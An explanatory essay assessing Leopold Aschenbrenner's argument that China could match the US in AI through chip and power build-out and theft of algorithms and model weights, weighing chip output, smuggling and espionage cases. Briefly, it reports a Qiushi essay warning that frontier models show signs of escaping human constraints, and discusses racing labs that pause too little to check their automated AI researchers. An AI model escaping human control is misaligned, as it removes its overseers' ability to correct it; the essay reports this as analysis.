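# Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that China could match the US in AI by outbuilding it and stealing its secrets

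## What Aschenbrenner argued in 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on where AI was heading. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or any other skilled remote worker, could plausibly arrive by 2027. He expected systems far smarter than people to follow soon after and give whichever country led at that point a decisive military advantage. He thought China had a fairly clear way to compete, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." In his view, many people were complacent in ruling China out because Washington had restricted the sale of advanced chips to it and the leading laboratories were in the United States and Britain.

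Aschenbrenner, who was born in Germany, joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than their makers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (2025). He disputes that reason. In the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had said an earlier security memo was why it fired him rather than just warning him. He had sent that memo to board members after a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. An OpenAI spokesperson said that raising these concerns "did not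 lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). He later founded an investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, which bet on chip, infrastructure and power companies. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and sold its portfolio to the financial firm Citadel, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (2026).

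### Compute, algorithms and weights

To build a leading AI model, a company needs data, compute and algorithms. Compute is computing power, which comes from many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre (a "cluster") and the electricity to run them. Algorithms are the methods used to design and train the model. A better algorithm gets the same result with less compute. In a training run, the company uses its algorithms and chips for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. These numbers, called weights, are the trained model. They fit in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training run.

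Unlike power stations, algorithms and model weights are information that a spy can steal. Aschenbrenner used "algorithmic secrets" to mean the methods that companies do not publish, which were fairly new in 2024. Until a couple of years earlier, the leading labs had published nearly everything, and he thought this explained why so many companies, including Chinese ones, had decent models. The leading labs had since stopped doing so, and he expected the gap between them and everyone else to widen.

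### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner makes his argument about China in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Free World Must Prevail". The argument has six premises, though he did not number them.

1. China can make adequate chips. They would cost more for the same performance than those of Nvidia, the American market leader, but he did not think this fatal. How many China could produce was, he granted, "a critical open question"; he claimed only a "very reasonable chance" of production at large scale within a few years.
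2. China can build power faster. He expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest clusters, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States possesses. He found it "quite plausible" that China would outbuild America.
3. American labs lead in algorithms. By default he expected Western labs to be "well ahead", because they had much of the key talent and, in his judgment, had made all the key breakthroughs of recent years.
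4. Their secrets are easy to steal. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks. He cited the indictment of a Google employee who, prosecutors said, got AI code past the company's monitoring by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting it as PDF files.
5. China can use what it steals. Chinese companies had already trained large models, so he expected them to have the practical skill that a stolen recipe leaves out.
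6. The Communist Party will mobilise once it takes AGI seriously. It would then put extraordinary effort into clusters, and billions of dollars and thousands of people into espionage. He allowed that the government might prove incompetent, or might come to see AI as a threat to itself and smother it with regulation. "But I wouldn't count on it."

The American lead in algorithms matters to Aschenbrenner's argument because it is the reason China would need to steal. If Chinese researchers could make the same discoveries soon enough, China would not need spies, and better security at San Francisco labs would not keep it out of the race. Patel asked him why China should fail to work out the next method if everybody can guess roughly what it will be. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner began, and turned to the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator,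 the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and colleagues talked him out of publishing. German physicists, relying on a faulty measurement of their own, ruled graphite out and used heavy water, which slowed their progress. The story shows that secrecy can set a rival back badly when the rival has made a mistake, but it gives no reason to expect Chinese researchers to make one.

His claim about security also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one, which he made more often, is that China will be able to steal the key algorithms "unless we lock down the labs very soon". He thought the labs could protect these secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people at a given lab need the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms keep comparable secrets for years. He also thought the labs did not need perfect security immediately. The Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet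 grasped the importance of AGI, so the labs only had to stay ahead of the espionage it was attempting at the time. In other passages he predicted without conditions that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. The weaker claim could still be true if that prediction proved wrong.

### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

China can learn how to train AI models by stealing algorithmic secrets, but it must still train its own models with its own chips and electricity. Aschenbrenner called the failure to protect these secrets "probably the most likely way" for China to stay competitive.

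Stealing a model's weights would give China the finished model. Aschenbrenner did not think this mattered much in 2024, because someone who stole GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have one model and no idea how to make the next. He worried about theft once a model could do AI research by itself. A thief could then run a great many copies of it as AI researchers and start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a rapidly increasing pace. He told Patel that a leading country might run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers and make a decade's worth of progress in a year. China could start an intelligence explosion with stolen weights "even if they had previously been way behind", and it would not need a training run to begin.

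Even with stolen weights, China would still need a great deal of compute to run copies of the model. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a hostile state with a third as much compute as America might run 33 million automated researchers against America's 100 million, which he thought was enough to be dangerous. Theft would therefore save China the cost of training, but the argument still depends partly on China's ability to build.

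Aschenbrenner wanted AI labs to protect their secrets years before they gave model weights the same level of protection. Weights would become highly valuable only once the model was AGI, but he believed the labs were already inventing the methods for building it. They were running short of fresh text to train on, a limit he called the "data wall", and were working on ways round it, such as having models learn by practising on problems instead of imitating human writing. A thief could use such a method in every later training run, just as the lab could, so a leak in 2024 would still be doing damage in 2027. He thought work on weight security also had to start at once, because it would take years to develop and require new hardware and differently designed clusters.

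### A worked example

Aschenbrenner combined compute and algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the United States has 100 units of physical compute and algorithms ten times as efficient as China's. The numbers are illustrative, not his.

| Case | China's compute | China's efficiency | China's effective compute | US effective compute | US lead |
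|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute, no theft | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Equal compute, secrets stolen | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| A tenth of the compute, no theft | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| A tenth of the compute, secrets stolen | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |

If China stole America's AI secrets, it would match the US with equal compute but be ten times behind with a tenth as much, so it would need scale as well as theft. Without theft, China would need ten times America's compute to catch up. Aschenbrenner expected China to build more than the US, but he did not claim a margin that large. This calculation also assumes that stolen methods work as well on Chinese chips as on American ones.

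He measured such gaps in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. In the interview with Patel, he estimated that training compute for the largest models was growing by about half an OOM, or roughly threefold, a year, and that algorithmic progress added about another half. The two gains multiply, so effective compute grows by about one OOM, or tenfold, a year.

A tenfold lead in algorithms alone amounts to two years of research, because algorithms gain only half an OOM a year, but a tenfold gap in effective compute amounts to one year, because compute is growing as well. In the scenario in the table's last row, China would reach America's present level in about a year if it kept up both trends. America would have advanced by another year by then, so China would have to grow faster than the trend to close the gap. In Aschenbrenner's argument, the power stations would make that faster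 growth possible.

Aschenbrenner's own figures fit this arithmetic. He told Patel that a few years of lead would be worth a cluster 10 to 30 times bigger, or even 100 times. At half an OOM a year, those multiples correspond to leads of two, three and four years. He also expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step. Dubach (2026), reviewing the essay's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, puts the total with those gains included at roughly five OOMs between GPT-4 and 2027, so a tenfold gap is about a fifth of the total.

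### What it would mean for China to match the United States

Aschenbrenner wrote that China could be "competitive" and could "match US capabilities". This could mean that the two countries have released models of similar quality. It could also mean that they are equally able to train the next frontier model, where frontier models are the most capable in existence at a given time. Or it could mean that they are equally well placed in an intelligence explosion, with comparable automated researchers and comparable compute to run them.

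Aschenbrenner's argument depends least on how closely China's released models match American ones. In 2024 he rated China's models as level, at best, with those of second-tier American labs, and he attributed much of their quality to methods and models that Western companies had given away. He could have made the same argument if China's models had been better, because close scores on public tests don't show who could train the next model without help.

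His claim about stolen algorithms depends on China being as able as the US to train the next frontier model. China would need current secrets and a comparable cluster for each new generation, because last year's secrets lose their value as the leaders advance. A single theft would be enough only if it captured the most important breakthrough, and Aschenbrenner thought such a breakthrough was coming.

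In Aschenbrenner's argument about stolen weights, China could be years behind in everything except clusters on the day before the theft and still enter an intelligence explosion level with the US. The race would then depend on who ran more copies of the model and who stopped less often to check what the copies were doing. He suspected that China would do better on both counts because it would have more power and be less cautious, so even drawing level in models "might be enough for them to win".

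### Why the length of the lead mattered

He argued that the United States needed a large lead over China, not just to come first. "A 2 year vs. a 2 month lead could easily make all the difference," he wrote, because he expected AI to advance very quickly once it was doing the research. He thought it might take about a year to get from AGI to systems vastly smarter than people. A country two years ahead could get there before its rival had begun, even if it paused for six months to make sure it could control what it was building. With a lead of only two months, it would still be partway through when its rival started, and neither country would dare to pause.

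Aschenbrenner argued that the same speed raised the military stakes. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give a country the kind of military advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. If two rivals were level, each would keep producing new weapons that upset the balance between them. He did not expect a treaty to hold in a close race, since either side could win by breaking it. But if the US were clearly going to win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

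Patel doubted that a two-year lead was possible, because several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Aschenbrenner replied that with the labs locked down "it would be two years", and that even six months would matter a great deal when a single year might bring five orders of magnitude of progress. But a long lead makes people safer only if the leader is willing to use some of it for safety work. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had publicly committed a fifth of its compute to long-term safety research and had not kept the commitment, because something else was always more urgent.

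## Can China outbuild the United States?

To outbuild the United States, China would need enough chips, enough electricity to run them and a government willing to spend heavily on both. It has the electricity but not enough chips. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker run by the research group Epoch AI, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The government's willingness is harder to judge, because a state that couldn't get enough chips would behave much like one that didn't want to race.

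### The claim that 7 nanometres "is enough"

Aschenbrenner based his case for Chinese chips on the 7-nanometre manufacturing process, which Chinese factories seemed to have mastered by 2024. Processes with smaller numbers fit more transistors into the same area, but going much below 7 takes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which US export controls keep out of China. He wrote that "7nm is enough!" Nvidia had made its A100 chip on such a process, and he believed that most of the gains in AI chips had come from better design.

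He also compared prices. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, charged about $17,000 for its Ascend 910B, which performed much like an A100. Nvidia's newer H100 performed about three times as well and cost $20,000 to $25,000. Nvidia's customers therefore got between 2 and 2.6 times as much performance per dollar. He gave the figure as "~2-3x".

In a footnote to Situational Awareness, he explained why China could live with higher costs. Making a chip, including its memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of the price Nvidia charges, because Nvidia's profit margin is so large. Chips in turn make up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most 10 to 12% of the total:

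0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 and 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

If manufacturing cost China three times as much, a data centre would cost 20 to 24% more, because manufacturing makes up 10 to 12% of the total. A determined state could afford that. A tenfold increase would add 90 to 108%, roughly doubling the cost, though Aschenbrenner thought China could bear one "without hugely increasing datacenter costs". He would be right only if the extra cost fell entirely on the logic die, the part of the chip that does the calculating, which he put at under 5% of the chip's price. Making the die ten times as expensive would add at most 27% to the cost of the data centre.

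The gap in value has grown since 2024. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B300 did about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, assuming the Huawei chip cost $20,000. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting customers more than $37,000 because memory had become expensive, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. At that price, the B300 does more than six times as many calculations per dollar.

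A rich government could still pay. The larger problem with the footnote is that Aschenbrenner calculated the cost of each chip, but China has more trouble getting enough chips than paying for them.

### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Analysts compare output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated processing power. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei is producing less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

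The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. In Epoch AI's central estimate, only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which limits the tasks they suit. The remaining 510,000, about a third of the total, use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out by the end of the year.

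Even the figure for Chinese-made HBM may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier. In 2024, Aschenbrenner remarked in another footnote that Huawei was still using Western HBM, and he wondered why export controls did not cover it.

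If Huawei had to use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output.

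The logic dies are a problem too. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese company TSMC does on the process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past a 5-nanometre-class process this decade without extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, also seems to be a constraint. Huawei cut the size of each logic die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres between its 2025 and 2026 chips. Epoch AI thinks it did so because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and because TSMC had made many of the older dies.

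A 7-nanometre process is enough to make a useful AI chip. The Ascend 950 has roughly half the processing power of an H100, and Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring hundreds of chips together. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Chinese chips are also displacing Nvidia's in China. But Huawei can gain market share there even while the country remains short of chips.

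China also has to catch up with an industry that is growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Huawei made nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, cites a forecast that Huawei's output will equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

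### Where the "tenfold" lead comes from

Commentators often put America's advantage in compute at about ten times. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives that figure for the total compute each country has and estimates that it is worth a lead of one to two years. The post also quotes a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. In that projection, America adds 31 times as much as China without smuggling and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. The two tenfold figures therefore measure different things, and other estimates give different numbers.

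| Source | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute that has reached each country since 2022 | about 7 times |
| Institute for Progress, quoted by Astral Codex Ten | Compute added in 2026, with smuggling | 10 times |
| Institute for Progress, quoted by Astral Codex Ten | Compute added in 2026, without smuggling | 31 times |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Compute each country could use if the US tightened its controls | about 11 times |
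| Epoch AI | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | about 25 times |

A factor of ten is a fair round number for the overall gap, but it slightly overstates the gap in existing compute and greatly understates the gap in chipmakers' output. The last row leaves out other AI chipmakers on both sides, including Google and Amazon.

All of these figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its numbers for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have verified. But H100-equivalents probably overstate the usable power of Chinese chips. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers get less of the chips' theoretical performance. The uncounted clusters would have to be enormous to turn a sevenfold American lead into a Chinese one.

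### Why spare electricity cannot replace chips

Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters to run short of power before chips. The trillion-dollar cluster he imagined would need 100 gigawatts, which he told Patel was more than 20% of American electricity production. For comparison, all the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

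American generating capacity had stayed roughly flat during the decade in which China added so much, but Aschenbrenner thought the United States had enough energy. It had nearly doubled its natural gas production in about ten years, and he thought that doing so again would power several trillion-dollar data centres. He saw permits, regulation and large technology companies' climate pledges as the obstacles. Dubach reviewed Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure, including this one, and judged in May 2026 that most had come true or were on course.

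Power may well limit the American build-out, but it does not necessarily limit China's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute and supplies its computing equipment with 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That comes to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, Huawei's entire AI chip output for 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. Filling a 100-gigawatt cluster would take about 48 million H100-equivalents, or 54 years of production at the 2026 level.

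Cheap electricity helps China tolerate inefficient chips. Horinger uses about three times as much power per unit of compute as the worldwide figures imply, although the two estimates may not count power in the same way. But once every available chip is running, another power station adds no computing capacity. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Horinger had only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

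A shortage of power in the United States could narrow the gap if American companies had to leave chips idle. But with a lead of seven to ten times, they would have to leave most of their chips idle before China caught up.

### China's use of American chips

Chinese companies have made up for part of the shortage with American hardware, which they bought and stockpiled before the export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers then brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of all China's AI compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

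They have also rented chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was generally legal, because the US controlled the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That month, unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

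Anthropic argues in its paper that Chinese labs have excellent researchers and plentiful energy but far too little domestic compute to compete. It says they have stayed close to American labs by smuggling chips, renting them overseas and training on the outputs of American models. It predicts that the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped these practices, and that the two countries could be about even if it did not. Anthropic competes with these labs and has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the independent estimates of Huawei's output support its claim that China is short of domestic compute.

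Chinese labs kept up partly by using chips that American companies had designed, which is neither outbuilding America nor stealing its algorithms, the two methods in Aschenbrenner's argument. This dependence also gives Washington control over much of China's short-term capacity. If the US exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

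The US loosened its controls on chip exports in late 2025, but in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks the Party would rather protect China's chipmakers, even if that causes shortages, and may fear relying on a supplier that could cut it off in a crisis. If China's government expected AGI within a year or two, it would probably have bought the chips.

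### Would the Party mobilise?

Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI once AI started to automate software engineering and companies began building trillion-dollar clusters. He compared China with Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and was competing hard a year and a half later. But Google designs its own AI chips and faced no export controls. Aschenbrenner was less sure of Chinese intentions than the essay suggests, telling Patel that he was "really uncertain" how seriously China was taking AGI and that he found the country's political debate impenetrable from outside.

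The American writer Richard Hanania, reviewing the essay, doubted that China would mobilise without prompting. He argued that governments seldom work out what would make them powerful and then do it, and that officials more often look at what their peers elsewhere are doing. His main example was biotechnology. Some Americans had predicted that China, having no religious objections, would race ahead with genetic enhancement. But when the scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited baby, Western ethicists raised an outcry and China sent him to prison for three years. Hanania added that if AGI was only two or three years away, the Party had little time to notice and start a crash programme.

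He feared that American policymakers would adopt the essay's view of AI as a national security contest and that China would then copy them. Aschenbrenner would thus have helped to give China the prompt it had lacked. He wasn't worried about Xi Jinping reading the essay. His advice was to quietly improve security at the labs.

Patel put a version of this worry to Aschenbrenner, who called it "a tough trade-off". He said people were already taking AGI seriously, so "the cat is out of the bag", and that the US could not prepare without broad public understanding. He hoped more people would read the essay in America than in China. This doesn't answer Hanania, who feared that Americans would read it and act on it.

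The prediction of a race could also be self-fulfilling without any imitation. If each government believes that coming second would threaten its survival, each will treat the other's precautions as preparations to win, and proposals for mutual restraint will look naive. American fears of a "missile gap" during the Cold War show that a country can race hard against a rival that is not actually ahead. Aschenbrenner would reply that the danger comes from the technology, regardless of what anyone writes about it. That is reasonable if AGI is as close and as decisive as he thinks, but otherwise the alarm could create much of the rivalry he was warning about.

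Lohn doubts that the two countries are in the same race. He told the commission that American companies are trying to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China is trying to maximise its reach with free models that are good enough for most purposes. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts models a year or two behind America's, spends a decade catching up in chips, and gets ahead by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. On this view, Aschenbrenner wrongly assumed that China shares America's goal. But a country with too few chips would have good reason to favour cheap models and practical uses whatever its leaders believed about AGI, so China might change its strategy if the shortage ended.

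The signs since then are mixed. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and its armed forces are buying commercial AI models, according to Anthropic. But China has not had a boom in data-centre spending comparable to America's. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less money to build with. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. People close to the Party are evidently thinking about the possibility that worried Aschenbrenner. The Party might respond by racing to build advanced AI, or by imposing the stifling regulation that he thought unlikely.

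If the Chinese Communist Party decided to race the United States in AI, it could build power stations and data centres quickly, but it would have to wait years for memory chips and lithography machines. It could expand its espionage against American labs much sooner.

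## Would stolen secrets or weights close the gap?

Espionage could bring China methods and finished models, but it would do little to relieve its shortage of chips. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sorted what a thief might take from an American AI company into models, algorithms, training data and hardware. Helen Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She told the senators that an algorithmic secret often amounts to a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs. The weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, so they would be harder to steal, though it is possible. Chip designs are the most sensitive hardware secrets, but they have limited use without a leading-edge factory.

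In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that China was probably already stealing Nvidia's chip designs from the company's suppliers in Taiwan. Even with those designs, Chinese factories would have to make the chips without extreme ultraviolet machines.

### What a stolen secret is worth

Aschenbrenner estimated that American labs' algorithmic secrets "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute" to whoever kept them. He assumed progress of half an order of magnitude a year, which would make that advantage a head start of two to four years.

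*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a similar rate. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The table converts both rates into the cluster size a head start would be worth.

| American head start in algorithms | Value at Aschenbrenner's rate | Value at RAND's rate |
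|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times the compute | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | 64 times |

The rates are close enough that the estimate depends mainly on the length of the head start. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be "years ahead" by default. But in April 2026 Lohn told the congressional commission that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. If the gap in algorithms is also about six months, stealing every secret would help China less than doubling its compute.

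That estimate of the American head start may be too low. Chinese labs might have stayed close partly because they were already getting American secrets, in which case the head start would be longer without theft. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

But rivals also learn a lot without spies. In *Why America Wins*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project says that companies study each other's models by talking to them, read published papers, and hire away researchers and question them. The group thinks this is why all the big AI companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. If a method would reach China within a year anyway, stealing it immediately saves China at most a year, which is worth about as much as tripling its compute.

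Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets mattered far more than export controls, which he said raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs by perhaps three times. AI Futures puts the increase at only about 60%. But both figures measure only price, and the controls matter more because they limit how many chips China can get. The United States has seven to ten times as much compute as China. The controls don't explain that whole gap, since AI Futures notes that Chinese companies were spending only about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Still, a stolen method equivalent to doubling or tripling China's compute would not close the gap.

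These multipliers understate the value of one kind of secret, a new way to train models. If Aschenbrenner was right about the data wall, a lab without such a method could not compensate with a bigger cluster. His case for the importance of secrets is much stronger if the labs were about to discover one and Chinese researchers could not discover it themselves.

A shortage of chips would also make theft more attractive. In a late 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the RAND researcher Lennart Heim said that efficiency breakthroughs often come from large-scale experiments. A country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so makes fewer discoveries. If it steals a result, it avoids having to run all the experiments that failed. But a method that an American lab developed on an enormous cluster may save less compute on a small one, and Aschenbrenner's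 estimate doesn't account for that.

### Could China use what it stole?

A common objection is that stolen documents leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Aschenbrenner answered it by dividing the knowledge needed to train a model into two layers. The bottom layer is the engineering skill to keep a huge, failure-prone training run going. This requires tacit knowledge, but he argued that Chinese companies already had it because they had trained large models. The top layer is the recipe, such as the model's architecture and the right balance between its size and its training data, which he thought someone could convey "in a one-hour call". He added that most improvements are separate changes to the recipe, so engineers can adopt one without relearning everything else.

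The objection holds for lithography machines. Lohn told the commission that building an extreme ultraviolet machine is difficult even with stolen designs. Keeping it running takes decades of experience, spread across teams of engineers. Heim made the same point about ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines. Thieves have taken its intellectual property, but new staff in the chip industry learn from experienced technicians and repeated test runs. He thought this kind of experience might matter less in AI because the field is much younger.

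The comparison mostly favours Aschenbrenner. A thief with ASML's blueprints would have no experience of building such machines, whereas a Chinese lab with an American training recipe has already trained many models of its own. His reply is weaker if the recipe consists of many small details. Toner includes "nuggets of practical know-how" among algorithmic secrets, and a lab's advantage may lie in hundreds of small adjustments to suit its own chips, software and data. Nobody could pass all of those on in an hour, and some would be useless on Huawei's chips.

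But Lohn warned that as businesses reorganise their work around AI agents, they turn their staff's experience into digital records that the agents can read. A spy could then copy knowledge that once existed only in employees' heads.

### Why China could steal everything and still trail

The AI Futures Project described a scenario in which China steals both American secrets and finished weights but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027.

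In the scenario, China puts two-thirds of its compute into a single national project, giving that project 10% of the world's total. American compute stays divided among competing companies, and the largest has 15 to 20%. The leading American project therefore has only one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese one, although America as a whole has five times as much as China. If China's share of the world's compute is nearer 10%, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, pooling two-thirds of it would give the Chinese project about 7% of the total, and the leading American project would have two to three times as much.

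Aschenbrenner imagined a hostile state with a third as much compute as America. China has much less than a third of America's national total, but by pooling its chips it could have about a third as much as the leading American company, so his assumption looks reasonable by that comparison.

Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of the weights of an AI system that could do AI research. Stealing them would save China the training run, but it would still need chips to run each copy of the system and the experiments that test its ideas. AI Futures modelled what would happen if a lab had a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, with the same compute. Progress sped up by only 25 times, because the researchers had to share the chips. The group also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

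Theft would give China the same model as the leading American lab, wiping out the lab's lead. But if progress is roughly proportional to compute, China would then advance a third as fast, because it has a third of the compute, and the lab could rebuild its lead. The lab could stop work for eight months of every year and still stay level with China, which is a longer pause than the six months Aschenbrenner wanted for safety.

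Even so, the danger he described remains. American companies use some of their chips to serve customers, which Heim said competes with research for compute inside the leading labs. A Chinese government that cared only about research could devote every chip to it and narrow the difference in speed. And if even the early stages of an intelligence explosion produce dangerous weapons, the slower country may get them too. Stolen weights would probably not let China win the race, but they could let it compete after being years behind.

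China may also want to steal weights sooner than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought weights would have little value until a model was close to AGI. According to Lohn, China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but leading models have become useful for hacking. When Lohn testified in April 2026, Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have had to steal the model to learn what it could do.

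### What thieves have taken so far

In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, the Google employee whose indictment Aschenbrenner had cited. Toner says Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. He took large amounts of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the AI chips that Google designs for itself. The conviction does not show that the Chinese government directed him, because the law doesn't require prosecutors to prove that. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that Ding was caught only because he did other foolish things, such as starting prominent companies in China and later returning to the United States.

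The hacker who broke into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 took algorithmic secrets. According to CryptoSlate's summary of a *New York Times* report, the hacker copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions but did not reach its code or the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI.

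In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks developers could use much of it to train advanced models, but she does not link the hackers to any government. The following month, attackers who had planted malicious code in widely used software packages got into two OpenAI employees' devices. According to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, the attackers took credentials that gave access to a limited set of the company's internal code.

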